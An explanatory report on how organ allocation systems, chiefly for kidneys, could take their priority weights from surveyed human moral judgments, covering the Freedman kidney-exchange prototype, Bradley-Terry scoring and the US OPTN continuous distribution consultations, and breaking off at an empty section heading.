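# Human Moral Judgments in Healthcare Allocation AI: Deference, Changing Values and the Case for Asking Again

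## What does an organ allocation system decide, and where do moral judgments enter?

An organ allocation system is the set of rules and software that decides which patient is offered a donor organ when several could use it. The system takes in medical facts about the donor and everyone waiting, and ranks the patients. Much of the ranking rests on medical factors such as blood groups, tissue types and estimates of how long a transplanted organ will last. But whether six years of waiting should outrank ten extra years of expected life is a moral judgment, which someone has to make before the software can run. At present, committees mostly make these judgments. Some researchers have proposed asking a wider group, including patients, clinicians and the general public, which patients should come first, and building their answers into the software. Kidneys are the usual test case. The vast majority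 of people on the US transplant list need a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026).

### Why health services ration kidneys

Kidneys clear waste and surplus fluid from the blood. A person whose kidneys have failed generally needs either a transplant or dialysis, the artificial cleaning of the blood. In haemodialysis, a machine outside the body filters the blood, usually in a hospital or clinic. In peritoneal dialysis, the lining of the patient's own abdomen serves as the filter, and the patient can manage the treatment at home. At the end of 2025, 2,034 people in Scotland were having haemodialysis in a unit, and only 242 were having either kind of dialysis at home (Public Health Scotland, *Scottish Renal Registry Annual report 2026*, 2026).

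Dialysis keeps people with kidney failure alive, but more than 80% of those on it cannot work, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026). A transplant frees the patient from dialysis. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues write in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) that a recipient typically gains decades of life, though this overstates the gain for older patients. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, which gives the official US statistics, Lentine, Smith and colleagues followed people who received a deceased donor's kidney in 2017–2019. Five years later, 82.5% of those aged 18 to 34 were alive with the kidney still working, compared with 66.1% of those aged 65 or over. Differences of this size make age and expected survival tempting grounds for priority.

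There are not enough kidneys for everyone who needs one. US surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, 21,052 from deceased donors and 6,521 from living ones, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026), published by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit contractor to the national transplant network. On 3 April 2026, 97,059 people were on the kidney waiting list, according to the American Kidney Fund, which also counts 557,869 Americans on dialysis. Most dialysis patients are therefore not on the list. Each hospital has its own criteria for listing patients, and the allocation software ranks only those a hospital has already accepted.

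Lentine and colleagues tracked adults who joined the US kidney waiting list in 2019–2021. Three years after joining, 32.4% had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 12.9% from a living donor, while 28.2% were still waiting. Another 6.7% had died, and hospitals had removed 19.8% from the list for other reasons. In 2024 alone, 3,743 people left the list because they died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant.

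Transplants depend on more than the supply of organs. An allocation rule decides who is offered a kidney first, but the surgeon decides whether to accept it. In 2024, 29.3% of the kidneys that US teams recovered from deceased donors for transplant were never transplanted. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist quoted by ABC News, points to a study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between hospitals in how fast patients get a transplant, partly because some surgeons accept organs that others refuse.

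### Waiting lists and swaps

Kidneys reach patients by two main routes that need allocation software, and the software does a different job in each.

An allocation system for organs from deceased donors ranks the patients who might receive them. In the United States, the organisation that recovers the organ enters its details into a national matching system, which lists possible recipients in order of priority. The first patient's transplant team must quickly decide whether to accept the organ, and if it declines, the offer moves to the next patient. Britain's system works in much the same way. *Kidney Transplantation* (2024), the policy of the public body NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), assigns the left kidney to the top-ranked patient and the right kidney to the second.

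In kidney exchange, a patient has a relative or friend who is willing to give a kidney, but the two are incompatible, perhaps because their blood groups clash. Two such pairs can trade, so that each donor gives to the other's patient. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. One pair has a patient of blood group A and a donor of group B. Two other pairs each have a patient of group B and a donor of group A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not with both. Either swap allows two transplants and leaves one group B patient without a kidney. There is no medical reason to prefer one swap to the other, so unless someone supplies another reason, incidental details of the software determine the choice.

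Real exchanges are larger, and include three-way rings and chains that begin with an altruistic donor who gives a kidney to a stranger. Programmes usually keep rings short because the operations in a ring should happen at the same time; otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. When rings of three or more are possible, finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so programmes need software. Britain's exchange runs its matching four times a year, using University of Glasgow algorithms that have handled three-way swaps since July 2008, according to the university's *Algorithms for paired kidney donation*.

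NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out the British software's goals in strict order of priority. The software first finds as many two-way swaps as possible, counting three-way swaps that have a two-way swap embedded in them. It then looks for the largest total number of transplants. Two further goals concern the make-up of the three-way swaps. If several solutions still tie, a points score decides between them. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier matching run they have been through and at most 68 points for everything else combined. The other points are for antibodies that rule out many donors, closeness of tissue match, and, as a small bonus, donors of similar age. Two earlier runs therefore count for more than all the other factors together.

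### Predictions, value weights and procedure

Any such system has three parts, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A *prediction* is a factual estimate, such as how long a given patient will live with a given kidney. The United States uses a formula called the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score. The formula, explained in the federal Health Resources and Services Administration's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025), uses the patient's age, years on dialysis, diabetes status and any earlier organ transplant. It is moderately accurate. Given two recipients, it correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with every available medical factor reaches only about 72%.

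A *value weight* is a number for how much a fact about a patient should count towards priority. The *procedure* turns predictions and weights into an offer by sorting a list or searching for the best set of swaps.

Suppose two patients are candidates for the same kidney. Patient A would probably live 20 years with it and has waited 2 years. Patient B would probably live 10 years with it and has waited 6. Everyone accepts these figures, and the procedure adds up points and offers the kidney to whoever has more.

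| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted years of life with the kidney | 20 | 10 |
| Years waited | 2 | 6 |
| Total at 1 point per predicted year, 1 per year waited | 22 | 16 |
| Total at 1 point per predicted year, 3 per year waited | 26 | 28 |

A gets the kidney under the first set of weights and B gets it under the second, although nothing about either patient has changed. A leads by ten years of predicted life and B by four years of waiting, so B ranks first whenever a year of waiting counts for more than two and a half years of predicted life. A more accurate survival model would improve the figures in the top row, but it could not determine whether a year of waiting should earn one point or three.

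The British rule for allocating deceased donors' kidneys contains numerical trade-offs of this kind. Most patients are ranked by points and earn one for each day they wait. The rule also sorts donors and recipients into four risk groups each. When a kidney comes from the lowest-risk group of donors, a patient in the lowest-risk group of recipients gets 1,000 points and a patient in the highest-risk group gets none. For these kidneys, a good prognosis is worth as much as 1,000 days on the list, or about two years and nine months. Patients also lose points when their age differs from the donor's. A 20-year-old loses 800 when the donor is 60. NHSBT publishes all these numbers, so anyone can check the trade-offs and object to them.

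Moral choices also enter through rules other than the weights. A British patient who has waited seven years moves into a top tier, ahead of everyone on ordinary points, even those with much better prospects. That rule reflects a judgment about how long anyone should have to wait. US policy makes a moral choice when it limits the use of its survival score. The formula could rank every patient for every kidney, but policy applies it only to the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest, and only to put the fifth of patients with the best predicted survival ahead of the rest. What to predict is also partly a moral choice. The score predicts how long a patient will live after a transplant, not how many years they would gain compared with staying on dialysis, so a patient who would do badly on dialysis might gain a lot from a kidney and still have a poor score.

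### Asking people for the weights

If the weights are moral, one way to decide whose morals they should express is to ask the stakeholders, meaning everyone with a claim to be heard on the rule: patients, donors, families, clinicians, officials and the public. A person's answer about which patient ought to have priority is a moral judgment. The pattern of priorities behind many such answers is that person's moral preference, and collecting answers to infer the pattern is called preference elicitation.

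The usual tool is the pairwise comparison, a question that describes two patients and asks which should receive the treatment. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put 60 of these to each participant in a session. Their fictional patients differed in eight ways:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
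- past violent crimes
- obesity
- hours of work per week the patient could manage afterwards
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

The British points rule assigns no points based on whether a patient has children, has a criminal record, drinks or is able to work. Surveys of this kind can therefore bring in considerations that the rule's writers left out, as well as adjust the weights of those already in it. Much of the dispute over using these surveys is about whether that is a merit or a danger.

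*Deference* here means letting people's moral judgments set the value weights, rather than the designer's theory or the machine's reasoning. It does not apply to predictions. A system could defer to the public on how much a year of waiting matters and still take its survival estimates from hospital records.

Deference also requires deciding when to ask people for their judgments. Keswani and colleagues describe a single round of questions as the standard approach to building morally aligned AI. This report uses *snapshot* to mean one round of judgments, from one group at one time, that serves as the lasting basis of a rule. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says in a survey one day that hospitals should share resources equally and the next day, with nothing relevant changed, that resources should go wherever they treat the most patients. A snapshot would record only one of these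 answers, depending on the day of the survey. The alternative is re-elicitation, which means asking again after the rule is in use and revising the weights if the answers warrant it.

A system is *misaligned* when it does not act on the values of the people it is meant to follow. An allocation system can be misaligned simply because it applies weights that its stakeholders never held or no longer hold. It does not need goals of its own, which the word often suggests in other writing about AI. Keswani and colleagues compare this with a film recommender that has fallen behind its user's taste. The consequences are more serious in medicine, where an out-of-date rule can send a kidney to the wrong person.

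### What hospitals use and what researchers have only tried

Points rules and matching programs allocate kidneys today, and committees set their weights, sometimes after consultation. Britain's current scheme is a well-documented example. In 2015, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) set up three working groups, one of them to examine the philosophy of allocation. According to NHSBT's *Kidney Offering Scheme*, the groups agreed on objectives such as fair access across regions. Analysts then simulated rival schemes using records of about 4,100 donors and 13,500 patients, looking for the best compromise between conflicting objectives. Clinicians, patient groups and lay members gave their views, and the scheme began in September 2019. According to NHSBT papers, committee members at meetings in 2025 discussed simulations of several changes to the top tier, including one that would remove the automatic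 place for patients who are very hard to match.

Consultation of this sort influences the people who choose the numbers, but no formula leads from what a patient group said to the 1,000 points in the risk table. Writing about exchanges in 2020, Freedman and colleagues went further and called the weighting often opaque and ad hoc.

Whether these systems count as AI depends on how broadly one uses the term. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) refers to AI systems already used in kidney matching. That software searches for good matches and estimates outcomes, but it has not learned its priorities from anyone's moral judgments.

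Rules that learn their weights directly from lay people's survey answers exist as research prototypes. Freedman and colleagues built one for kidney exchange and tested it in simulation. Its weights came from an online survey and were used only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. They call it a proof of concept and write that real use would have to involve medical experts, policy-makers and the exchange's own participants. The patients in their survey and in the studies by Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues were fictional, and no answer in any of these studies has affected who received a kidney.

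## How are survey answers turned into a rule that ranks patients?

Freedman and colleagues published every step of their kidney exchange prototype, so readers can trace how lay people's opinions enter the matching software. They used one survey to choose the patient attributes and another in which respondents compared patients. They then fitted a statistical model to the comparisons and changed the software to use the resulting scores. Freedman's undergraduate thesis at Duke University, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), gives the full questionnaires and the raw counts.

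### Choosing the attributes

For the first survey, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined a country writing a policy for its kidney waiting list. They listed at least four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and at least four that it ought not. The researchers asked an open-ended question to keep their own ideas from shaping the list.

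Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They discarded factors that matching software already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept only the categories that more people wanted to include than exclude.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (illness unrelated to the kidneys) | 44 | 9 |
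| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept only the top three factors because mentions fell from 44 for the third to 18 for the fourth. But these counts show which factors came to mind, not which ones people would approve. The researchers acknowledge that perhaps 30 of the 100 participants would have said yes to criminal record if asked directly. The instructions also gave age an advantage by using it as the example of a factor someone might list. The researchers chose that example because people often named age in informal trials and US policy already used it to some extent, and they hoped the distortion would be small.

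An attribute dropped at this stage cannot return later, so a respondent who cared most about a patient's children had no way to express that in the next survey. A few years later, Keswani and colleagues used a list of eight attributes that did include dependent children and violent crimes. The two research teams were studying the same problem but asked their respondents to consider quite different attributes.

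This step also filters out factors that people find morally unacceptable. Most participants thought it was unacceptable to prioritize patients by race, so the researchers left race out of the patient descriptions and the model could not learn to use it. They acknowledge that subtler forms of bias could remain.

### Twenty-eight choices

The researchers then gave each attribute two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old. Before diagnosis, they had either one drink a month or five a day. (Drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient from the list.) They had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. In the thesis, Freedman explains that the younger patient is 30 rather than 20 so that a young heavy drinker would not also be breaking the law. Three attributes with two values each make eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs.

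A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers judged all 28 pairs in random order. Workers read that a kidney had just become available and that they had to decide who received it. The two patients in each pair had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. Each worker earned a dollar. They took an average of seven minutes, or at most 15 seconds per choice.

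The researchers reversed the order of the two patients for half the respondents to check whether screen layout affected the answers. It had little effect. When Freedman fitted the model to each half separately, the two scores for each profile differed by at most 0.016, on a scale where the top profile scores 1.

The questions also mix facts with values, which is a more serious problem. Respondents read only a short description of how waiting lists work, and nobody told them how long someone with skin cancer in remission is likely to live. Freedman and colleagues write that whoever makes such judgments for a real exchange should be able to get expert advice on such points. A respondent who passed over the cancer patient may have thought that a second illness should lower a person's priority, or may have guessed that the patient would die soon, and the recorded choice would be the same in either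 case. If an allocation system combined such scores with a separate survival estimate, it could penalise the cancer patient twice for the same expected loss of life.

### From choices to scores

The survey produced 8,092 choices (289 people times 28 pairs). To turn them into one number per profile, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams. The model treats each comparison as a contest. Each profile i has a positive score p_i, and the probability that a randomly selected respondent picks i over j is

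P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A profile with twice its rival's score should therefore win two times in three. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the actual answers most probable. For example, if one respondent picks profile 1 over profile 2 and the next does the opposite, the probability of those answers is p_1 p_2 / (p_1 + p_2)², where p_1 and p_2 are the profiles' scores. This probability is highest when the two scores are equal.

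Freedman and colleagues give an example in which 100 respondents compare each pair of three patients, a, b and c. The fitted scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

| Comparison | Respondents choosing the first patient | Probability from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 63 of 100 | 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57) ≈ 0.64 |
| a against c | 72 of 100 | 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.40) ≈ 0.71 |
| b against c | 58 of 100 | 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) ≈ 0.59 |

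The match is close but not exact, because the model has only two adjustable numbers to reproduce three percentages. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers can set a's score to 1.00 and adjust the other two. Respondents favoured a over b by 63 to 37, which is odds of 1.70, and b over c by 58 to 42, or 1.38. The model requires the odds of a over c to be the product of these, about 2.35, but the survey odds were 72 to 28, or 2.57. The fitted scores give odds of 2.5.

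This multiplication rule is the main assumption of the model, and it follows from a simpler one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) sets out an argument that goes back to Bühlmann and Huber in 1963. Suppose that the number of comparisons each patient wins contains everything the data can reveal about the scores. Now take three answers that run in a circle: one for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a. Reverse all three. Each patient still has one win out of the three, so the totals are the same, and by assumption the data must be exactly as probable as before. That gives

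P(a beats b) × P(b beats c) × P(c beats a) = P(b beats a) × P(c beats b) × P(a beats c)

Rearranging this equation gives the multiplication rule for odds. If each patient's score is their odds of being chosen over a fixed reference patient, the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) includes a proof of a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ranking by Bradley-Terry score gives the same order as counting wins when every pair is compared the same number of times. The kidney survey meets that condition because every respondent judged every pair, so counting wins would have produced the same ranking. The Bradley-Terry model adds only how far apart the ranks are.

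The distances between these scores reflect how widely respondents agreed, not how strongly they felt. The top profile scores 1.000 and the runner-up 0.236 because respondents rarely chose against the top profile. Freedman and colleagues warn that this gap does not make saving the first patient more than four times as important. If everyone thought one patient very slightly more deserving than another, nearly everyone would choose that patient, and the scores would be far apart.

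### An apparent conflict in the published scores

The researchers fitted the model in two ways. The direct fit gives each profile its own score, while the attribute-based fit assigns an effect to each attribute and builds the profile's score from those effects. The two fits, as published, rank several profiles differently. For example, the direct fit ranks the 30-year-old light drinker with cancer above the 30-year-old heavy drinker without it, and the attribute-based fit reverses that order. The same figures appear in the journal article and in Freedman and colleagues' 2018 conference version.

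The conflict between the two fits looks like a layout error in the printed table, rather than evidence that the public's moral ranking depends on which fit is used. In the attribute-based fit, each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor, so a patient with two drawbacks should have the product of the two single-drawback scores. The printed scores for a young patient with cancer (0.132) and a young heavy drinker (0.291) multiply to 0.038, which should be the score of the young heavy drinker with cancer. The table instead gives that patient 0.089 and gives 0.038 to the healthy 70-year-old light drinker, who has only one drawback.

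Everything is consistent if the column lists the profiles in order from 1 to 8, but the researchers had sorted the rows by score. The last column below moves each number to the row where it seems to belong.

| Profile number | Patient | Comparisons won | Direct score | Attribute-based, as printed | Attribute-based, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
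| 3 | 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
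| 8 | 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

After the correction, both fits give the same order. The raw counts in the thesis also support this order, with 201 respondents choosing the young light drinker with cancer over the young heavy drinker without cancer, and 88 choosing the reverse. The error did not affect the simulations, which used the direct scores.

In the realigned column, cancer in remission reduces a patient's score to 29% of what it would otherwise be, heavy drinking to 13%, and being 70 instead of 30 to 9%.

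### Where the method of counting does matter

The raw counts do contain a real conflict about the two patients in the middle of the table, a 70-year-old light drinker with no other illness and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. When respondents chose between them, 151 picked the younger patient and 138 the older. Yet the older patient has about twice the score, and the model's formula implies that 66% of people would choose the older patient, when 48% did.

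The other comparisons explain this result. The healthy older patient faced three profiles that were worse in some respect and better in none, such as the 70-year-old who drank heavily, and beat each of them overwhelmingly. The younger patient faced only one such profile, and lost overwhelmingly to three that were better in some respect and worse in none. These lopsided results dominate the totals, so the ranking of two patients depends partly on which other fictional patients the researchers included.

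Another familiar method ranks one patient above another whenever a majority preferred the first in a direct comparison. Applied to the same answers, it puts every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old. Within each age group, it puts light drinkers above heavy drinkers and uses cancer only to separate patients who match on both age and drinking. This rule is much harsher on older people than the one the researchers simulated, although the two rankings differ only in fourth and fifth place.

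The majority was narrow, at 151 to 138. If seven respondents had switched, both methods would have produced the same order, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgments are not always consistent. The survey therefore cannot establish which of these two patients the public would put first. The software must still rank them, and the order it uses depends on the method of counting.

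### Using the scores only to break ties

The matching software accepts or rejects each possible ring of swaps, and no pair can be in more than one accepted ring. The ordinary version counts every patient as 1 and looks for the set of rings with the largest total. Freedman and colleagues kept that calculation and added another after it.

1. The software finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring everything about them except medical compatibility. Call this number Q.
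2. It searches again, this time for the set of rings with the highest total of survey scores, but considers only sets that give kidneys to at least Q patients.

In the earlier example, a pair with a group A patient could swap with either of two pairs with group B patients, so Q is 2 and there is a tie. Suppose one group B patient is a 30-year-old heavy drinker (0.103) and the other is a 70-year-old light drinker (0.070), and neither has cancer. The group A patient adds the same amount to both totals, so the software picks the swap that includes the 30-year-old.

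The scores can never reduce the number of transplants. If the algorithm has to choose between a ring of three patients and a ring of two, it chooses the ring of three, even if those three patients all have the lowest possible score and the other two have the highest. Freedman and colleagues have a good reason for this restriction, which is that their respondents only ever chose between two individual patients, so the answers can't be used to weigh the number of patients against their priority. In the thesis, Freedman suggests that a survey with questions about different numbers of patients could support such trade-offs in future.

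### What happened in simulation

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated exchange designed to resemble the US exchange run by UNOS. Each simulated day, some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the software searched for matches. Real matches often fall through because of a late medical problem or a surgeon's refusal, so each simulated match had a 50% chance of going ahead. They simulated five years 20 times with the ordinary software and 20 times with the prioritising version.

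Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. The rates could have differed, because choosing different patients now changes who is available later. The ordinary software matched every profile at about the same rate, while the prioritising version matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

That is a large effect for a rule that only breaks ties, and a further experiment found it mainly among pairs that are hard to match because of blood type. A group O patient can take a kidney only from a group O donor, and a group AB donor can give only to a group AB patient, so there are too few matches for all the pairs with such a patient or donor. Among these pairs, the survey scores substantially raised or lowered a patient's chances. All other pairs did about equally well under both versions. Since the easy-to-match pairs hardly contribute to the overall gap, the gap among the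 hard-to-match pairs must be wider than the overall figure.

So the public's view of a patient's age or drinking greatly affects someone with blood group O and has very little effect on someone who is easier to match. Respondents did not choose this outcome, because they compared two patients who were both compatible with the kidney, and nobody asked them whether priority rules should mainly affect people whose blood group already makes them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this outcome is a reason for or against prioritising.

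In a third experiment the researchers kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom. The match rates barely changed. Other sets of numbers with the same order also made little difference.

The order of the profiles probably matters more than the size of their scores because, when two equally large solutions differ by a single patient, the choice depends only on which patient ranks higher. The size of the scores can matter when the solutions differ by two or more patients. Suppose the choice is between helping the top and bottom profiles and helping the second and third. The original scores favour the top and bottom pair, by 1.003 to 0.339, while the evenly spaced numbers favour the other pair, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such conflicts evidently had little effect on the overall match rates.

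This result means that one weakness of the method, the questionable distances between scores, did little harm. But the result applies to tie-breaking, whereas in a points system, such as the one Britain uses to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, the size of each weight can decide who gets the organ.

### Sampling from many people's preferences

A single set of scores also gives a minority no influence once the order is settled. When the only difference between two patients was that one drank heavily, 11 of the 289 respondents chose the heavy drinker, but the software would favour the light drinker every time. On closer questions, the minority is much larger. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same survey answers and tried to preserve these differences of opinion.

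The method borrows the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model, which economists use to estimate demand when customers have different tastes. Here, the public takes the place of customers and patients take the place of products. Each member of the public has their own weights for youth, light drinking and freedom from cancer, and the value they place on a patient is the sum of the weights that apply, plus a random error. The model assumes that these weights follow a normal distribution across the population. Fitting the model gives estimates of the average of each weight, how much the weights vary between people, and how they vary together.

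Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive a kidney from the pair's donor. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population and do not depend on the donor's own opinions. As before, the software first finds the maximum number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among solutions with that many transplants.

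Freedman ran 50 five-year simulations for each of three versions: equal treatment, the single set of scores, and random draws. All three matched about 62% of patients. With the single set of scores, patients with the top profile were almost always matched. With random draws, each profile's match rate fell between its rates in the other two versions.

Freedman measured how well each version satisfied people's preferences by recording the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), in the preference order drawn for that donation. The median result was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with equal treatment.

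These figures are weaker evidence than they look because success was measured against the same random draws that the software was designed to satisfy. The version with access to the draws therefore had a built-in advantage over the two without it. An independent test would compare the outcomes with the judgments of people whose answers were not used to build the model.

Whether to settle respondents' disagreements by averaging or by lot is also a moral question, but the survey only covered which patient should get a kidney. Random draws turn the allocation rule into a kind of weighted lottery, in which a 70-year-old has some chance of priority because some people would have prioritized them. Some may find that fairer than a rule under which the majority always wins. But two patients with identical profiles can then have different priority on the same day because of a draw.

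The data also can't show how much of the variety in answers reflects real differences in people's views. Each respondent saw each pair only once, so an unusual answer could be a firm conviction or a slip made in a 15-second choice. The model includes an error term for slips, but there is little information to distinguish them from convictions.

### Everything the procedure fixes

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, for which they would want finer attributes as well as wider consultation. Better inputs would still leave a snapshot, however. Anyone who loaded these scores into working software would be fixing all of the following:

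- **Attributes.** Three categories survived the first survey, with two values each. The scores offer no direct answer for a 50-year-old, or for someone who has two drinks a day.
- **Respondents.** According to the thesis, almost half were between 26 and 35 and almost three-quarters were white. The researchers did not look for people with experience of kidney disease. They are also unsure what the right mix would be, since medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much a patient's children should count.
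- **Wording.** Five drinks a day stood for all unhealthy behaviour, and skin cancer in remission for all other illness. Freedman and colleagues caution that the greater weight on behaviour might not hold for other examples, such as drinking soda.
- **Form of the model.** The attribute-based fit applies the same proportional penalty for heavy drinking at 30 and at 70. People may not reason that way.
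- **Method of aggregation.** Counting wins, following head-to-head majorities and drawing weights at random give different rules from the same 8,092 answers.
- **Date.** The researchers collected the answers between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. The procedure has no step at which anyone asks again.

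## How does the US transplant system turn its community's priorities into points?

No exchange has ever used survey scores like those in Freedman's prototype, but the United States has partly adopted this approach for organs from deceased donors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, asked several hundred people to compare reasons for priority and converted their answers into percentages. It did this for lungs in 2020 and for kidneys in 2022. The OPTN has used a lung score to rank patients since March 2023, but the kidney score is still unfinished.

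### One score in place of categories

The older US rules sort patients into categories and offer organs to each category in order. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe how an organ from a child donor might go first to children within a fixed distance of the donor's hospital, then to very urgent adults within the same distance, and only then to children farther away. A child just outside that distance therefore ranks behind very urgent adults just inside it. In 2018 the OPTN decided to replace such categories, one organ at a time, with *continuous distribution*, in which every patient gets a composite score and no single boundary determines who comes first.

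The composite score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 100 points. Under the lung score that began in 2023, patients under 18 received 20 points. Those with blood group O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, received 5, and those with group AB received none.

The ratings contain moral choices as well as the weights. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formula for urgency, where d is the number of days a patient will probably live in the coming year without a transplant:

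urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A patient with no days left gets all 25 points. A patient who will probably live for half the year gets about 4, although a straight-line scale would give 12.5. The scale is curved so that only patients very close to death get most of the points. Survival after a transplant is scored on a straight-line scale. The lung committee drew up these scales with UNOS and later put them out for public comment as part of its full proposal, but the 2020 survey covered only the weights.

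### How ratings from 1 to 9 become weights

The OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a decision method associated with Thomas Saaty, for the consultations. Participants see two attributes at a time, each described as a type of patient, and state which should count for more and by how much. A rating of 1 means equal importance, and 9 means one attribute is extremely important compared with the other.

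Suppose a participant rates urgency 3 against waiting time, waiting time 3 against nearness to the donor's hospital, and urgency 5 against nearness. Each rating also fixes its reverse, so waiting time gets 1/3 against urgency. One standard way to find the weights is to multiply each attribute's ratings together, take the cube root (because there are three attributes), and scale the results to add up to 100%.

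| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Row product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/15 | 0.41 | 10% |

These ratings are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts three times as much as waiting time, and waiting time three times as much as nearness, then urgency should count nine times as much as nearness, but the participant said five. The weights are a compromise, with urgency counting about six times as much as nearness.

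The Bradley-Terry model uses the same multiplication rule, but it infers the distance between two patients from how many people agree. The AHP asks each person for the distance directly, so a slight preference that everyone shares should stay slight. But people think in words, and the method needs ratios. In the lung consultation, which Alcorn (2020) describes in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, a 3 was labelled "moderate" and a 5 "strong". Someone who thinks urgency is moderately more important is therefore recorded as thinking it three times as important. If the software counted "moderate" as 2 and "strong" as 3, the participant above would have weights of 54%, 30% and 16%, and the weight on nearness would rise by half without any change of opinion.

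A weight is also hard to interpret without knowing the two extremes it compares. Before consulting on lungs, the OPTN hired a research firm to infer the old lung policy's implicit weights from records of past matches. The firm estimated proximity's weight at 81%. That figure is based on comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and Alcorn notes that the weight is far lower at more realistic distances, though proximity still outweighs everything else. The kidney consultation had the same problem. Four days after it opened, the OPTN changed the description of the "very nearby" patient to make clear that the kidney would otherwise need a very long flight. Anyone who had already answered may have imagined a shorter trip.

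### The 2022 kidney consultation

Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the answers of 431 people, who took part between 27 January and 23 March. They compared eight attributes, which makes 28 pairs. Medical urgency ranked first and nearness last. Larkin also gives the overall direction of each comparison, and the 28 results fit a single order:

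1. a patient who can no longer have dialysis
2. a patient who is extremely hard to match
3. a child and a past living donor, with responses split between them
4. a patient likely to live long with this kidney
5. a patient who has waited 10 to 15 years
6. a liver recipient who now needs a kidney too
7. a patient a short drive from the donor's hospital

So the community as a whole did not contradict itself, at least on the order of its priorities. It ranked waiting time below five of the seven other priorities, which is striking because British patients earn a point for each day they wait.

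The participants' comments are in some ways more informative than the ranking, because they describe priorities that depend on the donor kidney. Several people wanted distance to count for more when the kidney was of poorer quality, because such kidneys tolerate delay badly. One would put children first for the best fifth of kidneys and hard-to-match adults first for the rest. A single weight per attribute cannot express either view. The committee could write rules that vary with the donor, but the survey's format did not let participants choose them.

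Other comments show that participants mixed predictions with values, much as Freedman's respondents may have done with cancer. One said a child would probably live a long time with a kidney anyway, so choosing between "child" and "long survival" made little sense. Others favoured people who had waited 10 to 15 years because they thought these patients were more likely to die soon, which is an argument about urgency rather than waiting time.

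### Who took part

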